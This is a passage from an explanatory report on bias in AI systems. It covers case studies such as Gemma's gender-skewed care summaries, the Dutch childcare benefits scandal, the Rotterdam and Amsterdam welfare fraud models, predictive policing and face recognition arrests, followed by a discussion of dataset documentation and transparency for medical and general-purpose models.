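The researchers could find the problem because they had the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records. They told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test does not show how many hospitals later used a revised algorithm.

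This is an unusually clear case of label bias. The model predicted cost well, and changing the label reduced the disparity even though the patients and most of the data stayed the same.

### Summaries of social-care notes

A general-purpose model can affect how care is allocated without scoring anyone. Some care services now use language models to summarize the long notes that social workers write about older people's needs. If a summary leaves out a woman's illness, whoever reads it may offer her less help.

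*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested this on 617 real case notes from a London council. Rickman made a male and a female version of each note, identical except for words such as "Mrs" and "he", and had four models summarise both at six lengths. The models were Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. The table gives the number of words about health in the summaries.

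| Model | Physical health, women | Physical health, men | Mental health, women | Mental health, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

Only Gemma's differences were statistically significant. Its summaries for men used 4.7% more words about physical health and 8.1% more about mental health than its summaries for women. The word counts overstate the certainty of these differences, because six summaries of the same note are not independent. But a separate test of how negative the summaries sounded, which accounted for this repetition, also found a difference between the sexes in Gemma.

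Individual summaries show why small differences in word counts could matter. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but mentioned only "health complications" for the woman. In another, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but the woman as independent "despite her limitations". Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men.

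The older models also sometimes described men and women differently. BART included in one woman's summary that she made unwise decisions about her care, but left this out when summarising the male version of the same notes. It also used more subjective language about men overall. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. This result may slightly understate its bias, because Rickman had used Llama 3 to tidy the notes and create the swapped versions, so it was summarising text in its own wording.

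Rickman's study did not follow any decisions about care, so it shows a risk of harm rather than actual harm. It also did not trace the difference to Gemma's training data. The models rarely invented diagnoses, so most of the difference came from what Gemma left out. All four models are now old, but the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 shows how much models of the same age can differ.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

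Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of their childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the entitlement later. From 2013 it used a *risk classification model* to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. If an application scored high, the authority suspended payments and an official investigated.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one input to the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that people without it received higher scores. The model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted to new cases without anyone programming each change. The officials who investigated an application could not see why the model had given it a high score.

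The worst harm came after selection. Officials could label a parent a fraudster over a missing signature or a late payment, then demand back everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If such a parent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years.

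The affair became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The data protection regulator had separately investigated the use of nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the regulator found the tax authority still held records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality in May 2018, four years after it should have deleted them. The regulator called the practice discriminatory and later fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the regulator found that the authority had not needed these data to assess applications, combat organised fraud or classify risk.

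Suppose two parents each received €20,000 and each forgot one signature. The model affects which of them an official investigates. The authority's policy determines that a missing signature can cost a family the whole €20,000, and the €3,000 threshold rules out a payment plan. A model without nationality as an input would have spread the investigations differently, but the families it selected would have faced the same penalties.

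The model discriminated partly because people had decided to include nationality as an input, not simply because its records were biased. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, notes that the model was only one way of selecting parents and that the extent of its role remains unclear. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the affair. The tax authority also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection.

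The number of parents who received compensation is a poor measure of the harm. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Each had received €30,000 or more, and senior officials had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

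In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a narrow model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) found that the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Investigators could visit homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, said repeated investigations had harmed her health, although investigators found that she had done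 nothing wrong.

The model learned from data on people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The labels did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on appearance.

The training data differed from the city's welfare recipients in at least two ways. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. This is representation bias in age, which affected the score far more than any other input, with younger people getting higher scores.

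The way the city chose people to investigate could also have skewed the data. Some cases came from random checks, and others from anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more violations than other methods, and most tips are about women, the records will link women with fraud even if men break the rules just as often.

The city paused the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its inputs could bias its results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The details emerged later, after Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through public records requests. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the code of a file of charts.

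The journalists then changed one characteristic at a time for everyone in the dataset and recalculated the scores. People were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged when recorded as women as when recorded as men. They were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when the several inputs that measure language skill indicated poor Dutch rather than good Dutch. Parents were 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall, but changing only parenthood made people just 1.09 times as likely to be flagged, so most of that gap came from other features that parents tend to share. A profile combining the traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

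These tests show what raised the score but not whether the score was wrong, because Lighthouse Reports did not have the fraud labels it needed to compare error rates between groups. It also could not determine how much of the disparity came from the skewed records and how much from the city's choice of inputs. The city had more direct control over the inputs than over the records, and it later acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

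The model was not very useful either. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, the model would have found one in about 32 of every 100 investigations, compared with 21 for random selection.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, selected new welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had previously done. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 inputs, which did not include sex, nationality or age, and also tried to exclude proxies such as postcodes.

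The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of recipients in practice.

The city tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022 without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

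| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, however, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged, as the third row shows. By the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The measures give different results because the share of applications recorded as worth investigating also differed, at about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones.

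The model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly equalised the share of applicants wrongly flagged in each nationality group. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for that.

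In a 2023 pilot, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

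The training data probably explain the excess of investigations. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will overestimate the number of suspicious cases where they are less common. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected this by raising the threshold from 0.56.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women were wrongly flagged and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce a gap of 22% or more only about one time in 30. Reweighting can also fail when new applicants differ from those in the old data.

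People flagged in the Smart Check pilot faced real investigations, which could delay payments they needed, but nobody has reported harm on the scale of the childcare affair. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the government's Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff.

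In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling as a whole because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so the city's investigations produced the records for the next version. Predictive policing can create the same kind of feedback loop. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and a model trained on those records may send them back to the same places.

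Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and police record an offence only when a patrol sees it. Police used to patrol district A more, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in district B. Each month a model sends eight of ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, and each patrol records five offences.

| Month | Total recorded in A | Total recorded in B | A's share |
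|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| 5 | 260 | 90 | 74% |
| 12 | 540 | 160 | 77% |

District A's share approaches 80%, although the two districts have equal crime. If the police instead divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the share would stay at 60%, so the error would not grow, but new data would not correct it either.

Reports from residents weaken the loop. If residents of each district also report 20 offences a month that patrols don't record, A's share approaches 67% with the eight-to-two split. With proportional patrols, it slowly returns to 50%. Another remedy is to divide the offences that patrols record by the number of patrols. In the table, that gives five per patrol in both districts, which shows that the districts are equal.

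The best-known evidence is also a simulation. In 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although survey-based estimates suggested both groups used drugs at similar rates. But PredPol's developer said the system used crimes reported to the police, not drug arrests, so the simulation does not show what happened in cities that bought it.

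In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, police officers patrolled places chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues reported in 2018 that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The analysts used similar crime records to the algorithm, so the trial could not detect a bias that both shared. Brantingham and another of the researchers had helped to found PredPol.

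Inaccuracy can be a more basic problem. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the system's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against reported crimes and found that fewer than 1% were correct. The city's police said they had rarely used the predictions, so any help or harm there was probably small.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition in two main ways. A retrospective search compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs, and live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. As the laboratory tests showed, false matches are more common for some groups than others.

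In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software that British police used to search custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory had measured how often a search returned a match when the person was not in the database. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men but 9.9% for Black women.

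The Guardian reported that police leaders had ordered a higher match threshold for the software after learning of the bias in 2024, but reversed the decision when forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Unbalanced training data may have caused the unequal similarity scores, but the published error rates cannot establish that. Whatever the cause, police chose to keep the low threshold. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in tests.

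A false facial recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest only if officers act on it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor-quality shop camera image to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft had then picked him out of a set of photos. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant.

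In both cases the police treated a witness's choice as confirmation of the match. That choice was not independent of the match, since software selects people for their resemblance to the suspect and a witness may well pick the same person for the same reason.

The Washington Post counted eight known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. Seven of the people arrested were Black. This fits the higher false match rates for Black people, but the count is small and also depends on whom police search for and whose photographs they hold. The newspaper found that officers had often skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi.

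More cases became public in 2026. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, had spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Software had suggested her as a match, and a detective judged that her features, build and hair fitted the suspect's. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a man of South Asian heritage, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. The force said officers had made their own visual comparison after the software's match.

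Better training data could make false matches rarer and more equal between groups, but would not eliminate them. A system that wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million will produce about ten false candidates when it searches ten million photographs. Police therefore need other evidence, whatever the suspect's race. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly followed one.

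## What can documentation of data and models reveal?

Lighthouse Reports could study Rotterdam's training data only because the city released it by mistake. Most people who buy, use or regulate a model depend on what its makers write about it, and researchers have proposed standard documents to make those accounts more useful. Documentation of a dataset can show who is missing from it and where its labels came from, but test results are needed to show how often the finished model fails for each group.

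### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed an idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a set of questions for the people who create a dataset:

- *Motivation*: why did they make it, and who paid?
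- *Composition*: what does each record contain, which groups of people does the dataset identify, and how large are they? If it is a sample, does it represent the larger set?
- *Collection*: how, when and from whom did they get the data, and did those people consent?
- *Processing and labelling*: what did they remove or change, and did they keep the raw data?
- *Uses, distribution and maintenance*: what is the dataset suitable for, and who looks after it? *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists a further question under uses, whether the composition or processing could affect later applications.

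Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers for the same reason. Researchers have since used language models to extract this kind of information from existing dataset descriptions. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) is one example. This may save readers time, but it cannot recover facts the creators never wrote down.

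Other proposals are similar. In 2018, Bender and Friedman designed data statements for language datasets. A data statement describes the variety of language and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators, so a developer could learn that annotators had labelled posts in a dialect they did not speak. Holland and colleagues proposed dataset labels, which summarise a dataset's contents in a standard format, like a nutrition label on food.

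The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in 2025, advise people who compile health datasets to record which groups are included, which may be missing and why. They also advise developers who use the data to identify groups at risk of harm and test their models on those groups.

A model card describes the finished model. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that a card has nine sections, including the factors that may affect performance (such as a person's skin type or the camera used), the test data, and the results for each group. Developers who cannot disclose their training data should at least say how it is distributed across groups.

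*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the original proposal, also recommends reporting results for combinations of groups. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of younger men, 30% of older men, 30% of younger women and 10% of older women, and the four groups are equally large. The error rate is 20% for men, women, younger people and older people, so the disparity is visible only in the results for combinations of age and gender.

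### What a datasheet would reveal about one dataset

Suppose a hospital offers 20,000 photographs of the retinas of patients with diabetes to developers who want to build a model that detects diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness. The table gives some of the answers in the datasheet for the photographs.

| Entry | The hospital's answer | What a careful reader could infer | Still unknown |
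|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 12% of the photographs are of patients over 75 | Older patients may be too rare | Whether a model would do worse for them |
| Sampling | Patients who came to a screening appointment | People who missed appointments are absent | How their eyes differ |
| Labels | "Disease" if the doctor referred the patient to a specialist | The label records a decision, which may differ from the true diagnosis | Whose disease the doctors overlooked |
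| Annotators | One doctor for each patient | Nobody measured how often doctors disagree | Whether they disagree more about some groups |
| Processing | Staff removed 2,000 blurred photographs | Some patients have dropped out | Who those patients were |
| Collection | Two clinics with different cameras | A model might use the camera as a clue | Whether it would |

The entry on blurred photographs shows how a correct total can hide uneven removals. Cataracts are more common in older people and can blur a picture of the retina. Suppose 3,300 of the original 22,000 photographs were of patients over 75, and staff removed 900 of those. That would leave 2,400, or 12% of the final dataset. The hospital would have discarded 27% of the older patients' photographs and only 6% of everyone else's, but its datasheet gives a single figure, equivalent to 9%. A breakdown of the removals by age would reveal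 the difference.

The label entry is probably the most useful one in the table. A reader who knows that "disease" means the patient was referred can ask whether doctors refer some groups too rarely. Disclosing that the health-cost algorithm used future cost as its label would likewise have prompted questions, although the researchers still needed patients' records to measure the disparity.

Historical bias is easier to overlook because every answer in the documentation may be accurate. For example, the hospital's poorer patients may have come for screening only once their sight had begun to fail. The dataset could then include many poorer patients but few with early disease, and a developer who checked only the number of poorer patients would miss the gap.

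Gebru and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that a label measures what it is supposed to, though it may contain enough information to show that the label does not.

People with access to the data can test for shortcuts directly. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a tool called G-AUDIT to do this, described in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. It considers an attribute's utility (how much it reveals about the label) and its detectability (how easily a model could pick it up from the input). An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. In the eye photographs, the camera would score high on both if one clinic saw sicker patients and its camera produced a recognisable kind of picture.

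In one collection of medical images, image height, image width and year of collection carried the highest risk. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. A table of patients by sex and race would not have shown these risks. The tool identifies clues that a model could use, but developers still have to check whether the trained model uses them.

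### Why composition is not enough

Women made up 48% of the images in the Boston X-ray collection, yet classifiers trained on it missed more disease in women than in men. A datasheet would have shown the nearly even split but not the difference in missed disease.

An overall test result can hide it too. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a disease, 470 of them women, and a model detects 840 cases. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 84%. If all 160 patients it missed were women, it detected only 310 of the 470 women, or 66%, and every one of the men. In general, the lowest sensitivity a group could have is

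1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ (the group's share of true cases),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, applied this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies. They too calculated that sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, but they used women's share of all patients (47%), whereas the formula requires women's share of patients with the disease. If that share were only 30%, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 47%. If a group has 14% of the true cases, a model could miss all of them and still reach an overall sensitivity of 86%.

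The formula gives the worst case and is not evidence that the Lunit product has such a gap. But a hospital that knows only the overall figure and the mix of patients cannot rule one out.

Results for each group are informative only if the group is large enough. If a model detects 18 of 20 tuberculosis cases in a group, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. To narrow the interval to about five points either side, a study needs about 140 patients with tuberculosis in each group. If 10% of its patients have the disease, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Even then, the difference in sensitivity between men and women is uncertain by about seven points either side.

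By this standard, Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of the 21 datasets used to test commercial tuberculosis products were probably too small to compare men and women. Results for small groups are still worth publishing because other researchers can combine them across studies.

### How much do makers of medical AI disclose?

Walston and colleagues found 545 published studies that tested a total of 252 commercial radiology products on patients. In 392 of the studies, the researchers gave the number of patients in at least two groups defined by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 studies (14%) gave both the number of patients and the model's results for the same kind of group, and eight did so for race or ethnicity.

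More recent studies were no more likely to include results by group, and funding from the manufacturer made no clear difference. One researcher carried out the review, which raises the risk of missed or misjudged studies, but a few mistakes could not explain such a large shortfall.

Reviews of medical devices authorised in the United States give percentages that seem to conflict, mostly because the reviewers counted different things. All the reviews in the table relied on public information.

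| Review | What it covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier review cited by Almarie and colleagues | 692 devices, 1995–2023 | Race or ethnicity of test patients | 3.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices, 1995–July 2023 | Demographic make-up of test patients | 4.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | The same 691 devices | Performance for separate groups | 8.7% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices, 2024 | Sex, or race or ethnicity, of patients | 45.8% |
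| Almarie and colleagues | The same 168 devices | Race or ethnicity of patients | 15.5% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered trials of devices authorised by December 2025 | Any analysis by group | 26.5% |

The figure of 45.8% comes from Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The paper's summary gives 15.5% as the share with "demographic data", but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. The fairest comparison over time is therefore between 3.6% and 15.5%, which is a clear improvement, though most devices still lack this information. Demographic data also does not show a hospital how well the device worked for the patients described.

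Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also looked for performance results by group and found them for 60 of the 691 devices, usually by sex or age, and by race or ethnicity for only 17. The share of devices with results for any group rose from 2.5% among those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% among later ones. The FDA's 2021 recommendations on monitoring bias may have contributed, but a comparison of two periods cannot show that. Walston and colleagues found no such rise in journal articles, so manufacturers may have responded to the regulator while researchers' habits stayed the same.

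The last row of the table has a much smaller denominator than it seems to. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to registered trials. Nine of those trials included any analysis by group, and three included one by race or ethnicity. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they may have missed some.

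None of these reviews can show tests that manufacturers ran but did not publish. The FDA may have seen results that its summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing between two products has not, so unpublished tests are of little more use to it than no tests.

### Missing and mistaken group labels

Reporting results by group requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, and patient records of race and ethnicity can be missing or wrong. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reports that one New York City health system had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. When patients there recorded their own, 66.5% chose a different category from the one in their file. Hospital clerks have sometimes guessed a patient's race or ethnicity from their surname or appearance.

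Random mistakes of this kind make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in group A and 30% in group B, the groups have equally many cases, and the records put a quarter of each group's patients in the other group. The miss rate for patients recorded as A is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, and for those recorded as B it is 25%. The apparent gap is 10 points, half the true one. Mistakes that are not random could also exaggerate or reverse a gap.

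Tsalidis and colleagues want developers to state on the product's label how they obtained the data on race and ethnicity and how reliable it is. They also recommend that hospitals let patients report their own race and ethnicity, ideally before the visit, and explain why they are asking. In one survey, 28% of patients were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk.

Some people have strong reasons not to disclose their identity. Raman and colleagues point out that disclosure can put non-citizens and queer people at risk of surveillance. They suggest collecting only the attributes an audit needs, storing them separately from other data and restricting access to auditors and public agencies. Totals for each group can still be published, though totals for very small groups might identify individuals.

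### What companies disclose about general-purpose models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of openness among developers of general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

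Part of that fall comes from changes to the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several harder to satisfy. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to give. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation also fell, with 30% of the companies contacted submitting a report, compared with 74% the year before.

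Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, averaging 15% on five indicators: size, mix of languages, mix of subject areas, outside access, and enough detail for others to recreate the data. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five. Companies averaged 31% on indicators about how they acquired their data.

A high score would not settle questions of bias either. The five indicators cover the people who wrote the text only indirectly, through the mix of languages. A company could satisfy all five without disclosing how much of its English text came from Nigeria or was in African American English.

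Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM scored 95 overall on the index and satisfied every indicator on data, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the two companies ranked just below it, and these customers may demand more information than the public does. The index covered companies' main models as of May 2025, and most of the companies have since replaced those models.

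### Searching text that nobody can count by group

Even a fully open developer could not break down its web text by authors' sex, age and ethnicity. Most pages do not state these details, many have several authors, and organisations write a large share of them.

Software can guess an author's group from the writing, but when a group is rare, most of the authors assigned to it may not belong to it. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a particular dialect, and a classifier is right 99% of the time, both for documents in the dialect and for all others. In a million documents, it will correctly label 990 of the 1,000 in the dialect but also mislabel 9,990 others, so only about 9% of the documents it labels as dialect will be in the dialect. A developer can estimate such errors by having speakers of the dialect check a sample, but cannot treat the guesses as a reliable count of authors by group.

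Corpus search tools answer narrower questions more reliably. One of them, infini-gram, first sorts every position in the text in dictionary-like order by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 halvings. An auditor could use such a tool to compare how often "the surgeon said she" and "the surgeon said he" appear, without knowing who wrote either phrase. If the developer kept the unfiltered text, searches can also show whether a filter removed most pages that mention a certain group.

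Tracing tools start from a model's answer. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase but does not prove that the model learned it there. A stereotype is more likely to come from thousands of loosely similar sentences than from one identical passage.

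Influence methods aim to estimate a training document's causal effect on a model's answer by approximating how the answer's probability would change if the document had been left out of the training data. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document, but this would take far too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. Retraining is practical for a few large changes, such as the pronoun swap in Pythia's training text.

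Outsiders can use these methods only when they have the training data, and for most leading models they don't. Many companies describe a model as open because anyone can download its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. But a public consortium in Switzerland released its model's weights, data and training code, so full release is possible, at least for a publicly funded project.

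Test results are therefore the main evidence about most general-purpose models, but the tests also need documentation, because the same model may treat groups equally under one prompt and unequally under another. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards", in which developers would have to report results for each group, the kinds of prompt used, the settings that control randomness in the output, how much the results vary between runs, and refusals. If a model answers fewer questions from one group, a comparison of the answers alone would not show this.

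### What should providers disclose?

Raman and colleagues doubt that providers of general-purpose models can ensure fairness by curating their training data. Whether a dataset is representative depends on how the model will be used, which the provider often does not know. Removing offensive material can also make a model less useful for legitimate work. For example, researchers have used language models to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. A model altered to avoid racist language might no longer be able to find these clauses.

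They would instead have providers study how their own decisions affect fairness, including which biases persist through fine-tuning and how much further training it takes to correct them. Providers that cannot afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. They would also have providers disclose whom they supply and for what purposes.

A list of a general-purpose model's customers could help researchers trace the source of a bias. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks women too low, and the recruitment firm blames the underlying model while the model's provider blames the firm's fine-tuning data. If researchers know of ten other firms that use the same model for recruitment, they can test those tools too. A similar bias in all of them would point to the model or to something common in hiring data, while a bias in only one would point to that firm's own choices. The list would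 also show when many employers depend on one model.

This proposal would also require deployers to disclose which groups their users belong to, how the system uses a person's history to tailor its answers, and what people use it for, though some of this would go only to auditors. Deployers would have to test the system before and after release.

Wan and colleagues put more weight on the data, calling access to training data and information about it essential for reproducing research and interpreting test results. Rishi Bommasani is an author of both papers. The two papers' positions are compatible in principle but differ on what to ask for first if companies will not disclose everything.

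The evidence on bias transfer gives each side some support. In the occupation experiments, the fine-tuning data alone were enough to produce nearly the same bias, so access to the pretraining data would have explained little about the finished classifier. But associations from pretraining survived when nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted them, so a deployer who could search the pretraining data would know better which associations to look for. Outsiders may also need the data to test a provider's claims about its own choices, because they cannot repeat an experiment on data they do not have.

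Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a complete list of contents would be insufficient, because it would not explain why developers included some things and left out others. For example, the largest companies run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how those crawlers choose pages. Earlier research found that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Orr also objects that developers usually write documentation afterwards and present improvised decisions as an orderly plan, which hides where they could have decided differently. Following Gebru and colleagues' advice to answer each question while doing the work would partly meet this objection.

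Companies often reply that such details are trade secrets, as xAI has done in a legal challenge to a Californian disclosure law. This objection is stronger for the exact method of filtering web pages, which could help a competitor, than for error rates by dialect, which would reveal little about how a company built its model. Raman and colleagues accept that some information might go only to regulators or certification bodies. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns against relying on private disclosure, arguing that it cannot create the same trust and accountability as public disclosure. A regulator can check confidential data, but applicants and patients then have to trust its judgement.

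Someone deciding whether to use a particular product can learn more from its results by group on the intended task than from the training data, because those results would reveal a failure whatever its cause. Information about the data and the supply chain is more useful for correcting the failure or finding out who is responsible for it.

### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Documentation can become paperwork that nobody acts on. A hospital might read that a model's training data includes few older patients and buy the model anyway, because no competing product has better data or because the person who reads the datasheet does not decide what to buy.

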